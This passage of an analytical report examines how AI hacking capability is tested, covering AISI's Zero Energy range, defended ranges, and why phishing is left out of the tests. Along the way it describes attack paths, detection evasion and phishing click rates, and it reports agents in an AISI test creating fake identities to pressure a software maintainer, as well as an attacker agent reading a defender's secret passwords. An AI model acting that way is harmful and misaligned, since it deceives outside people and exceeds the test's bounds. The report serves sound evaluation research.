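According to Zorz, the weakness was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI concluded that the models had in effect started from assumed compromise, although they still had no password.

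This made the test easier than AISI intended. How much easier is unknown, because nobody can tell from these runs whether the models would have got past the outer machines. The error matters less for the rest of the attack, because AISI's ranges normally assume the attacker is already inside the network. The result is better evidence of what the models can do from inside a network than of whether they can get in from the internet. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so exploiting a misconfigured router is a realistic skill, but a company without this mistake would be harder to attack.

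AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets from the rest of the system. Switching the protections off could have made the attack easier, but not harder. It made no difference if the models never needed anything the protections guard, and Zero Energy still matches companies that also leave them off in this respect.

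The machines were also missing recent security updates, since their patches dated from before September 2026 and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November. This made the test easier than attacking a company that installs every update within days, but perhaps not much easier than attacking an ordinary company, given how slowly the organisations in Verizon's study fixed even the flaws that attackers already use. Tollgate, with its small IT department, could well be further behind on updates than Zero Energy.

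These gaps may also explain an apparent conflict between two tests of GPT-6 Astra. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, and the model broke into it every time. Irregular found that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network with outdated patches and some protections turned off may not be fully hardened in Irregular's sense.

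Other differences probably made Zero Energy harder to hack than a typical company. Nobody works there, so nobody reuses a password, leaves one in a text file or opens a fake invoice. The network also has little of the clutter that builds up over the years, such as forgotten servers and former employees' accounts.

An exercise by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, suggests how much this can matter. Its red team, a group of authorised attackers, took over the Windows networks of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes the attack on one of them. The team got in through a web application whose built-in accounts still had their default passwords. This let it send emails from an internal address, which tricked employees into giving it access to four workstations. Unsafe default settings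 then helped it take over the whole network. Afterwards it found readable passwords on an administrator's computer and cloud access keys with no expiry date.

Almost every step of that attack relied on an employee's mistake or something the organisation had neglected, and Zero Energy offered the models few such openings. Real networks can also be harder to attack, since employees sometimes report strange emails and old servers give an attacker more to search through. But judging by the CISA exercise, the lack of people and clutter probably made Zero Energy harder to break into than many real networks, and so made the models look less capable than they would be there. The exercise was a single attack by a human team, so it can't show how large the effect is.

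Zero Energy kept everything on its own machines, which AISI calls unusual today. It had no cloud identity service, which checks logins over the internet on a company's behalf, and it is unknown whether this made the network easier or harder to attack. A cloud service can give an attacker new ways in, such as a stolen login session or a badly made connection between the office and the cloud. It can also remove weaknesses, because a specialist provider maintains it and can block suspicious logins. The Astra models researched systems on the company's own premises, and it is hard to say how much of their skill would carry over to cloud services.

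The network's small size also makes it harder to attack in some ways and easier in others. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but less to navigate. More machines would probably help an agent that reads quickly and keeps searching, but they would hurt one that loses track of what it has found.

The effect of the test's narrow goal also depends on the attacker. It probably makes the test easier than a real ransomware attack, but may make it harder than simple theft. Recovering one password hash is a clear task, and the agent can tell when it has finished. The test ends before the agent has to do what Tollgate's attackers would still have had to do, which was to find the contracts, copy them out, delete the backups and encrypt the servers, although control of the chief administrator's account would make much of that work easier. A thief who only wants the contracts may not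 need such a powerful account, because a file server that too many employees can open would be enough.

The test conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Security software was running, but nobody monitored or responded to its alerts, which made the test easier than attacking a company with a working security team. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download a missing tool, which probably made the test harder.

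These biases may not all cancel out, because they apply to different companies. Zero Energy was easier to attack in several important ways than a bank with up-to-date machines, every protection switched on and a security team that works through the night. But it was probably a harder target than Tollgate, which has servers it has forgotten about, late updates, 600 employees who might open a malicious email, and no one checking its alerts after six in the evening.

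### An open alternative

Outsiders can't run their own models on AISI's ranges. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tried to fill this gap with AgentCyberRange, publishing its networks, its tasks and the software that runs and scores them. In one part of the benchmark, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the other, they start from an entry point and spread through one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 internal machines in total.

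That comes to about 20 machines per network, the same as The Last Ones. The advantage of AgentCyberRange is its variety. An agent that happens to suit one network must still handle seven others, which partly answers the objection that Zero Energy is a sample of one. The networks also contain services without flaws, and the agent can't reach every machine directly, so it has to work out which machine leads to which. Some networks have antivirus software, decoy machines or a monitor that reacts to suspicious behaviour, none of which The Last Ones had.

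The best of the six systems that Liu and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks with the least help, and 33.0% when the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had. Finding the flaw was evidently a large part of the difficulty, as it was for older models on CyberGym. But even with this information the system failed two thirds of the web tasks, so it also had trouble exploiting flaws whose location it knew.

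These percentages can't be compared directly with AISI's. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in two or three runs out of ten. On AgentCyberRange's networks, it scored 31.7% with the least help, which means it solved about a third of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues describe it as still far from taking over the networks completely. The testing limits also differed. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the scores are best read as a baseline, not as the limit of what agents can do now.

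AgentCyberRange tests breaking in through a website and spreading through a network separately. A good score on both would not prove that an agent could break in and then spread using whatever access it had gained. Zero Energy was supposed to test both in one attack, but the router error prevented this.

The open benchmark also has unplanted paths alongside the planted ones, because it uses real software with flaws that its designers did not know about. The agents found some of these flaws, including a previously unknown one that let an attacker write files to a machine running ComfyUI, a popular program for making images with AI. A range built from real software can therefore have planted paths and still test for original discoveries, as long as the scoring program can recognise a success that nobody planned.

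### What realism costs

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Testers can still use it to distinguish these models from weaker ones and to compare their speed and cost with those of later models, but it can no longer show whether a stronger model has a higher success rate. If models keep improving at this pace, testers may need to start building the next range before they finish the current one.

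Building a range is expensive, but running it is fairly cheap. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did not get as far. Time limits testing more than money does. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted almost two days, and AISI often has only a short period with a model before its release. Testers can run copies of a network side by side, but they will still have a dozen long runs, compared with hundreds of short ones on a puzzle benchmark.

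Companies that sell ranges can spread the cost of building them over many customers. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made networks as well as custom ones. But a network becomes harder to keep secret as more people use it, and secrecy protects a range from contamination, as it does a CTF. Liu and colleagues accepted this risk when they published AgentCyberRange. Publication also lets other researchers check their results and look for faults in the networks.

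Outsiders can't do the same for a private range. Readers know about the misconfigured router because AISI disclosed it, and they rely on AISI to have found and reported any other important errors. Its openness about this one is a good sign. But the error got through even though AISI had experts review the design, worked with a specialist company and spent months building the range. Less careful testers have probably made similar mistakes without knowing it.

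Correcting such an error can make later results impossible to compare with earlier ones. AISI plans to test models from other developers on Zero Energy. If it repairs the router first, their results will not be comparable with those of the Astra models, but if it doesn't, every model will have the same head start. The next version of the range should help. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside.

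## Missing defenders: how detection and response change the result

In most tests of AI hacking, nobody tries to stop the agent. Even AISI's Zero Energy range, which had security software, had no security team watching, as Thesis9 notes. This matters because defenders limit how many mistakes an attacker can make before losing access.

### What a security team does

Suppose Tollgate pays a security firm to watch its network. Tollgate's computers record who logs in, which programs start and which machines connect to each other, and they send copies of these logs to a central system. Software searches the logs for signs of an attack and raises an alert when, for example, a payroll clerk's account tries to log in to forty servers at three in the morning.

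An analyst then has to investigate, because the cause may be harmless, such as a backup job that an administrator set up under the wrong account. If the attack is real, the team isolates the clerk's computer from the network, locks the account and changes any passwords the attacker may have seen. It also has to look for other machines the attacker controls, since an intruder who keeps even one can start again.

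Defenders have to detect and respond to an attack before it finishes. In Mandiant's investigations, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A team that needed two weeks to notice Astra would find out long after the attack had ended. This comparison is rough because many human intruders work hard to stay hidden, and a noisier agent would probably be noticed sooner.

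### What "defended" can mean

In a report, a "defended" network may be one with automatic protection, a penalty for raising alerts, or active defenders. These affect an agent quite differently.

Automatic protection blocks an action without waiting for a person. For example, antivirus software deletes a malicious file, or a login page stops accepting passwords after ten wrong guesses. That attempt fails, but the agent can try something else, and nobody investigates.

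Testers can penalize an agent for raising alerts by running monitoring software and deducting points, or ending the attempt, when the agent sets it off. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the testers have to decide how severe the penalty should be. If they end the attempt at the first alert, they assume a security team that reads every alert and always judges it correctly, whereas a small deduction implies a team that barely responds to alerts.

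Active defenders investigate and respond during the attack, so the agent has to deal with a network that keeps changing. A password it stole an hour ago may stop working, or a server it was using may go offline.

The Last Ones, AISI's earlier range, had neither automatic protection nor active defenders. Zero Energy added only automatic protection. The institute has known about the problem since at least early 2025, when Ghanem listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of capture-the-flag challenges. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI plans to simulate networks with real-time incident response and endpoint detection, which is software on each computer that looks for suspicious behaviour.

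### Why defenders matter most for retries

An agent in an undefended network can keep trying until something works. Defenders make each failed attempt risky, and we can use a little algebra to calculate how much difference this makes.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defenders catch a failed attempt with probability d. The agent then succeeds on a given attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)d it fails and the defenders catch it, which ends the attack. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed and is back where it started, with the same chance of eventual success as before. If S is the chance that the agent succeeds before the defenders catch it, then

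S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that defenders catch a failed attempt (d) | Eventual success of a weak agent (p = 0.2) | Eventual success of a reliable agent (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

Without defenders, both agents are certain to get in eventually, so an undefended test with a large enough budget won't show a difference between them. Against defenders who catch half of all failed attempts, the reliable agent succeeds more than two and a half times as often as the weak one.

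Detection lowers even a reliable agent's chance of completing a long attack. An agent that passes each of 32 steps 80% of the time will eventually complete the attack if it can retry without limit. If defenders catch one failed attempt in ten, and catching one ends the attack, the agent's chance of completing it falls to about 45%. If they catch half, it falls to about 2%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the agent never runs out of tokens. An agent that learns from its failures will do better than the formula predicts, but one that lacks the skill will never get in. The formula also assumes that defenders notice only failures, although a successful step can raise an alert too. It keeps their vigilance constant, although it would probably rise after a first alarm. On the other hand, it treats getting caught as the end of the attack, when real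 defenders may lock one stolen account and miss another.

Criminals who fail at one company can also try another. A gang with a one-in-three chance of getting into each company has an 87% chance of getting into at least one of five, if the attempts are independent. Good defenders therefore reduce the risk to their own company much more than they reduce the chance that a gang willing to take a ransom from any company will get in somewhere.

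### AI defenders on a simulated network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent defend a network while another attacked it. They report that the defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops the CAI agent, and some for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks to armed forces, governments and companies.

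Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. The attacker had to discover the network for itself, while the defender had administrator access to the machines it protected.

The researchers used two open-source networks, with 60-minute attempts, and two professional exercises from CYBER RANGES, with no fixed time limit. On the open-source networks, they tried a single defender on one machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a central defender controlling all of them. In the professional exercises, the defender got full documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start.

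| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without defence | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | One machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| Small, 6 machines | Every machine, or central | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Larger, 30 machines | One machine (three placements) | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| Larger, 30 machines | Every machine, or central | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
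| Enterprise exercise | Whole network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Military exercise | Whole network | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

On the enterprise network, the Opus defender changed all the staff passwords but not the monitoring system's default password. The attacker got into that system, found a new administrator password in the logs of the defender's commands, and took over the network in 12 hours instead of 4. On the military network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later.

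The headline range of 0% to 55% leaves out many of these results. With a defender on only one machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. When alias2-mini defended the enterprise network, the attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines (about 85%), as many as it had with no defender. That defender had locked itself out of its own computer after four hours.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each of the 20 defended set-ups, although they write that agents this variable need repeated runs. In one set-up, the attacker captured 21 flags against a defender, one more than with no defence, which gives some idea of how much chance affects the results.

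The drop from 16 machines to none in the military exercise is particularly hard to interpret. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the network, and it gained only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The researchers stopped both defended runs in under seven hours because the attacker was making no progress. The attacker also took no machines in the run defended by alias2-mini, even though alias2-mini never detected the attack and had mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own computer. The main obstacles were strong passwords and limits on login attempts, which the network already had. The Opus defender found and blocked the attacker, but the alias2-mini run suggests that the attacker might have failed in that time without it.

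The researchers also didn't score whether the network remained usable. On the 30-machine network, the defenders that completely stopped the attacker used firewall rules so strict that nobody could reach any server. If Tollgate's security team did this, the factories would stop receiving orders.

The attacker was also told to be stealthy, but it scanned the network and guessed passwords thousands of times. The researchers acknowledge that this noise probably made the defenders look better than they were. So the experiment is decent evidence that defenders can slow or stop an agent, but the effect would probably be smaller against a quieter attacker at a company that has to stay open.

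Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that defended ranges will stay difficult, because better models improve the defenders as well as the attackers. That would help with saturation, but if both sides improve equally, the score stays the same even though the danger to a company without an AI defender has grown. To track attackers over time, testers would have to keep the defender fixed. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes an experiment that instead keeps the attacker fixed and varies the defender.

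### Defending without switching everything off

Attack-and-defence competitions deal with the problem of unreachable servers by taking points from teams whose services go down. In 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches of this kind between AI teams on the training platform Hack The Box. In each 15-minute match, both teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent attacking and one defending, all running Claude Sonnet 4.

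Across the 46 team results, defence succeeded more often than attack only when repairing a flaw was enough to count as success. Teams repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases and broke into the other team's machine in 28.3%. But the defending agents often damaged their own machines, for example by changing login settings unrelated to the flaw. Teams repaired a flaw and kept all their services running in 23.9% of cases, and did both and kept the attacker out in 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the 28.3% for attack.

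Attackers may still have had a large advantage. For the strictest definition of defence, the 95% confidence interval for their lead runs from −3.6 to 29.7 percentage points, so the data don't show that attack and defence were equally hard. The comparison is also awkward because repairing one flaw is a much smaller achievement than securing a machine, and because a team could meet the strictest definition partly through its opponent's incompetence.

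The agents also needed people to redirect them when they got stuck, and 15 minutes was too short for many attacks. The model dates from 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that the defenders' success rate fell by more than two thirds when the researchers changed the definition of success, even though the agents and matches were the same. A test that includes defenders but ignores uptime will make defence look too easy, and so make the attacking model look less dangerous than it is.

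### Why a fair defended test is hard to build

RAND has called for tests with active defenders, but warns that they cost more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that beats three trainees may lose to an experienced team, so neither result measures the agent alone. Human defenders also learn from one run to the next. Watching a dozen runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take them about 185 hours, or more than a week of round-the-clock shifts.

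AI defenders are cheaper and easier to reset. The central defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session on the open-source networks. But testers have to keep them separate from the attacker. In one experiment, the two agents shared a host machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

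A realistic test with defenders also needs false alarms from ordinary activity. Suppose Tollgate's security firm receives 200 alerts a day, has time to investigate 20, and can't tell which are most serious. If one alert comes from an intruder, the firm has a 10% chance of investigating it. In a simulated network with no ordinary users, every alert may come from the intruder, and the defenders could catch every failed attempt. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds on one attempt in five would then get in 20% of the time in the simulation and 71% of the time at Tollgate.

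A fair test therefore needs realistic background traffic, meaning the ordinary logins, emails, downloads and errors of a working company. Researchers have struggled to produce it for more than 25 years. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems. For privacy reasons, the laboratory used artificial traffic that imitated traffic at an Air Force base and added artificial attacks. In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann called both the traffic and the attacks realistic.

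In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had published too little evidence for this. The evaluation scored each system partly by its false alarms, which come from background traffic. But nobody had shown that the artificial traffic caused false alarms at the same rate as real traffic.

McHugh had reasons to doubt that the laboratory's test traffic was realistic. Real internet traffic contains a lot of malformed but harmless data that can look like an attack, and nothing in the published record suggested that the laboratory had included it. The test traffic was also surprisingly light. On four days that McHugh checked, it averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. More traffic should mean more false alarms,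 so the evaluation may have made the detection systems look better than they were.

The attacks were unrealistic too. Only about a fifth were probes, in which an attacker just looks for weaknesses, but probes were by far the most common kind of attack in practice. Most of the attacks also hit the same few machines, so a developer could have improved a system's score by making it watch only those, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

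McHugh argued that experimenters who use an artificial environment have to show that it doesn't distort the results, for instance with a pilot study, but did not claim to know that these faults had done so. Builders of a defended range could meet McHugh's standard by running the same detection software on their network and on a real company's, and comparing the false alarms.

Artificial traffic has remained a problem since then. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) compared nine features of real and artificial traffic and found that two real datasets from different places resembled each other more than either resembled the artificial ones. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, still calls lack of realism the crucial limitation of laboratory traffic.

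### Many real networks have few defenders

A test without defenders can be realistic, because many organisations monitor their networks badly or barely at all. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which staff ran AI models against a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model chained five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, though a more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials.

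This was one exercise on one platform, but the institute knows more about AI hacking than almost any company. If its basic alerting system missed the agent completely, a small business using a similar product is unlikely to do better.

Mandiant's figures also suggest that monitoring is often poor, since only about half of the victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves. These figures may overstate the problem, because a company that stops an intruder within minutes has less reason to call in an incident-response firm. Monitoring quality varies a great deal. In the CISA exercise that IntelFusions described, one organisation's security team caught the attackers within two minutes, and the other's never did.

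Zero Energy has no defenders, which is a serious flaw for predicting an attack on a well-monitored bank but matters much less for Tollgate. Testers could cover both cases by running the same network with several levels of monitoring and publishing the success rate at each.

Testers could also learn from undefended runs by leaving the monitoring software on and recording when it first detects the agent. *Synthetic APTs* measures stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the first detection, and records what triggered it. An alert doesn't prove that a security team would have responded, but an agent detected in the first ten minutes of a 15-hour attack gives defenders far more time to respond than one detected in the last hour.

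## Why tests leave out the deception of people

The simulated networks described so far have no employees for an agent to deceive. An attacker targeting Tollgate, which has 600 employees, may need to deceive only one of them. How much this omission matters depends on how often real attackers get in by deceiving someone, and the best-known statistic on this is easy to misread.

### How often breaches involve people

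Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of the more than 22,000 breaches in its 2026 report. The category covers every unintentional human contribution to a breach, including an administrator leaving a database open to the internet, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers deceived someone.

The security company DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition, when the total was 60%. Abuse of passwords and other credentials appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the total, because the groups overlap. Security Boulevard's *The Humanity of Data Breaches* (2025) explains that a phishing email often leads its victim to give away a password or install malware.

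The attackers' first step is a better guide, and it shows that deception is a common way in but not the most common. In Verizon's data, roughly one breach in five began with phishing or pretexting. This figure leaves out breaches that employees caused through error or misuse, as well as any deception later in an attack. Among manufacturers like Tollgate, 13% of breaches began with phishing and 38% with software flaws, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026).

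Deceiving people seems to matter more to attackers who use AI. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had taken action against for malicious hacking. Of the techniques for breaking in that these users sought AI help with, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% involved software flaws. The data come from one company's models, so other attackers may differ. Phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in recent years, and Verizon suggests that AI help may not have made phishing more successful against organisations. Still, hacking tests leave out the method of entry that these attackers most often wanted help with.

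### Which reasons testers give, and which are guesses

One reason AISI has given, as Ghanem explained, is that its ranges skip the break-in to focus on what an agent can do afterwards. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it only justifies leaving out deception used to break in, not deception used later in the attack.

Liu and colleagues say that AgentCyberRange does not evaluate phishing or social engineering. The omission is more surprising from Rodriguez and colleagues, who describe phishing as one of the main ways attackers get in and mention that a test could simulate users' behaviour. None of the 32 sample tasks they list involves deceiving a person, and their other 18 tasks are variants of those. They don't explain why. The format may be part of the reason, since all their tasks are CTFs and a program can check a flag more easily than it can check whether someone has been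 fooled.

Most of the other likely reasons are also inferences from how researchers work. The most obvious is consent. A person who falls for a test message may feel humiliated or worry about their job, and a more realistic test can also be more intrusive. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a scenario in which a university finds its fake phishing emails too simple. To improve them, its engineers train a language model on staff correspondence and build a copy of the university's website.

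The need for consent is a good reason not to deceive strangers, but it doesn't explain why testers leave deception out altogether. Companies routinely send fake phishing emails to their own staff, and Verizon's report draws on 8,395 such campaigns. Researchers can also recruit volunteers.

The law is probably a smaller obstacle to testing deception than it seems. In the UK, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intent to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to map the stages of a fraud. A tester who sends volunteers a harmless link doesn't appear to meet the definition. Other laws still apply, such as those on personal data, and the rules differ in other countries.

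A stronger reason to leave out deception is the danger that agents will contact people outside the test. An agent with an email account can write to anyone. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported that in July 2026 agents in an AISI test created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

Even a tool that works as intended can involve people who never agreed to take part. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that researches a person online and then writes them a personal email. It researched the wrong person in 4% of cases, and its profiles could include the names of a participant's colleagues. Testers can prevent this by cutting the agent off from the outside world, as Liu and colleagues did, but then the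 agent has no people to deceive.

*Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a paper on phishing, describes experiments on people as costly, slow and unable to cover many kinds of attack. Testers can reset a server after every attempt, but a volunteer who has fallen for one message will be more suspicious of the next. Time may be a bigger problem than money. Heiding and colleagues offered each volunteer only $5, but they also needed an ethics review, a recruitment campaign and about a week for people to respond, which is hard to fit in before a model's release.

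Finally, testers tend to treat persuasion and hacking as separate risks. AISI measures hacking on its ranges and has a separate framework for fraud. This separation makes sense for romance scams, which needn't involve a company network, but less sense for a message from someone posing as Tollgate's chief executive, which could be the first step of a hack.

### Trying it on volunteers

The most direct substitute for a real victim is a volunteer who agrees to join a study without knowing exactly what it will test. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists. The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails but didn't mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. Afterwards they explained the deception.

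The researchers divided the volunteers at random into four groups. The first received an ordinary scam email, and the second received one written by human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the third group's emails, using information the tool had gathered about each person. The same system wrote the fourth group's emails, but a person could correct them before they were sent. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, had compared similar kinds of email, with GPT-4 as the AI model.

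| Source of the email | Clicked in the 2023 trial | Clicked in the 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts or their method | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI had caught up with human experts within about a year. That may be true, but half of the apparent change came from a drop in the click rate for the human experts' emails, from at least 69% to 54%. Human experts presumably didn't get worse at writing emails in a year, so differences in the volunteers or the messages must have mattered a good deal.

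The 2024 comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. This fairly reflects what AI makes affordable, since an automated email cost about four cents and doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes. But the comparison doesn't show that the AI would match an expert who had researched each target.

The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so the 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from roughly 35% to 72%. The trial could show that the AI's emails worked much better than an ordinary scam, but not that they worked as well as the experts'. Testers would need about 375 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 54% and 64%, and they would need new volunteers for every new model.

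It is hard to say how these click rates would carry over to Tollgate. The volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, and they were expecting targeted emails, which probably made them easier to fool. But only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, so some may never have seen the message. The researchers also reworded the ordinary scam email until email programs stopped blocking it, so even that group's 12% click rate is for a message that got past the filters.

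Other trials have found much lower rates. Mai and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Heiding and Lermen in which six models wrote phishing emails that deceived 11% of the older volunteers. Verizon analysed companies' own exercises and found a median click rate of 1.4%. These results suggest that click rates depend on the recipients and the situation at least as much as on the model. Because the people, messages and settings differed, the rates can't be used to compare the models.

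### Replacing the victim with another model

An AI model playing the victim would solve most of the practical problems. It can't suffer harm, it keeps no memory between attempts, and it costs very little. Meta tried this in 2024 in CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests in which one model tried to persuade another playing the target. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* describes other research in which GPT-4 was given a personality based on five standard traits and asked to react to phishing emails.

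A tester who uses a model as the victim decides how gullible it is, perhaps without noticing. Heiding and colleagues also used models to detect phishing, and found that they did significantly better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what the email was for. In a first test of 20 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught every phishing attempt, including some that had fooled people. It was acting as a detector and not pretending to be a busy employee, but the result suggests that models don't naturally react to these messages as people do. A prompt that makes the simulated victim more trusting could raise its click rate to a human level or well past it, and the tester couldn't tell which without human data.

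Researchers in other fields have compared simulated people with real ones, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews such comparisons. In one, researchers ran studies with 3,200 people and compared their responses with those of models told to adopt the same identities. Others used standard personality questionnaires or games that measure trust. One questionnaire study concluded that models could not yet replace human respondents.

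None of this shows how a simulated employee would respond to a phishing email. To check, researchers would have to send the same messages to real and simulated people and compare the responses to each one. As a starting point, a realistic simulation of the volunteers in the 2024 trial should click on about 12% of the ordinary scam emails and about 54% of the personal ones. The simulation would also have to predict responses to messages that its designers hadn't used to adjust it. Until a simulated victim passes such a test, its click rate mainly measures how well one model can persuade another.

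### Grading the messages

The third substitute uses no victim. Experts, or a program following their instructions, rate how useful the model's text would be to a criminal.

To build AISI's framework for fraud and cybercrime, Mai and colleagues chose three crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. Some versions of the questions stated the criminal purpose openly, and others sounded innocent. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The researchers then ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models.

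GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 6 for usability and, separately, for how much it added to an ordinary web search. On the usability scale, where 2 meant generic information and 4 meant material ready for immediate use, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Mai and colleagues concluded that current risks from text-generating models were relatively minimal.

This conclusion is about models that often refused to help. When the questions sounded innocent, the highest predicted usability score, 3.26, went to a small Llama model with its safety training removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, scored 1.45. The small Llama model is unlikely to be better at fraud, and the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* identifies safety training, rather than capability, as the main influence on the results.

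The framework is therefore useful for judging how much a model as released would help a criminal. It is a poor guide to the most a model could do, which hacking tests run with safeguards off are meant to measure. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, even with safeguards on.

The test also didn't require anyone to believe the messages. The questions were fixed in advance, so the model never had to respond to a victim who had doubts. The framework covers only text, although phone calls were the second most common way attackers got in among Mandiant's cases. For the comparison with web search, nobody ran any searches, so the experts relied on their own judgment of what a search would find.

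GPT-4.1 agreed reasonably well with human graders on usability, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between the humans. But graders can agree and still be wrong about what fools people. Heiding and colleagues' trial offers a small hint of this. In the group where a person could correct the AI's emails, the researchers changed the wording of 48% of them, yet the click rate was 56%, compared with 54% without corrections. Most changes were minor and the groups were small, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, also says the evidence linking people's judgments to their behaviour is limited.

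### Why a click is not a breach

In the 2024 trial, people who clicked arrived at a survey. After a click, Tollgate's attackers would still need the employee to type in a password or open a file, and they would then have to get past a second login check or the security software.

In an invented example, half of the recipients click, 40% of those type in their password, and the attackers get past the second login check in 30% of those cases. The attackers then gain a working account from only 6% of recipients, so a click rate of 50% can overstate the danger to any one person.

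A low click rate can also understate the danger to a company, because attackers can email many employees. At Verizon's median of 1.4%, an email to 50 employees has about a 51% chance of getting at least one click, and an email to all 600 would get about eight clicks. If 12% of clicks led to a working account, as in the invented example, emailing all 600 would give the attackers about a 64% chance of getting at least one account. Both probabilities hold only if employees decide independently and nobody raises the alarm. One person who reports the email early could protect everyone else.

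Counting clicks also leaves out pretexting, an important form of deception. Verizon distinguishes it from phishing because it involves a live exchange with the victim, whereas a phisher sends a message and waits. A help-desk worker who resets a password after a convincing phone call, for example, hasn't clicked on anything. In company exercises conducted by phone, including text messages and calls, the median success rate was about 2%, which was 40% higher than by email. There were only 35 such campaigns, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but testers who use only email may be measuring the less effective method.

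### Attacks that combine deception and hacking

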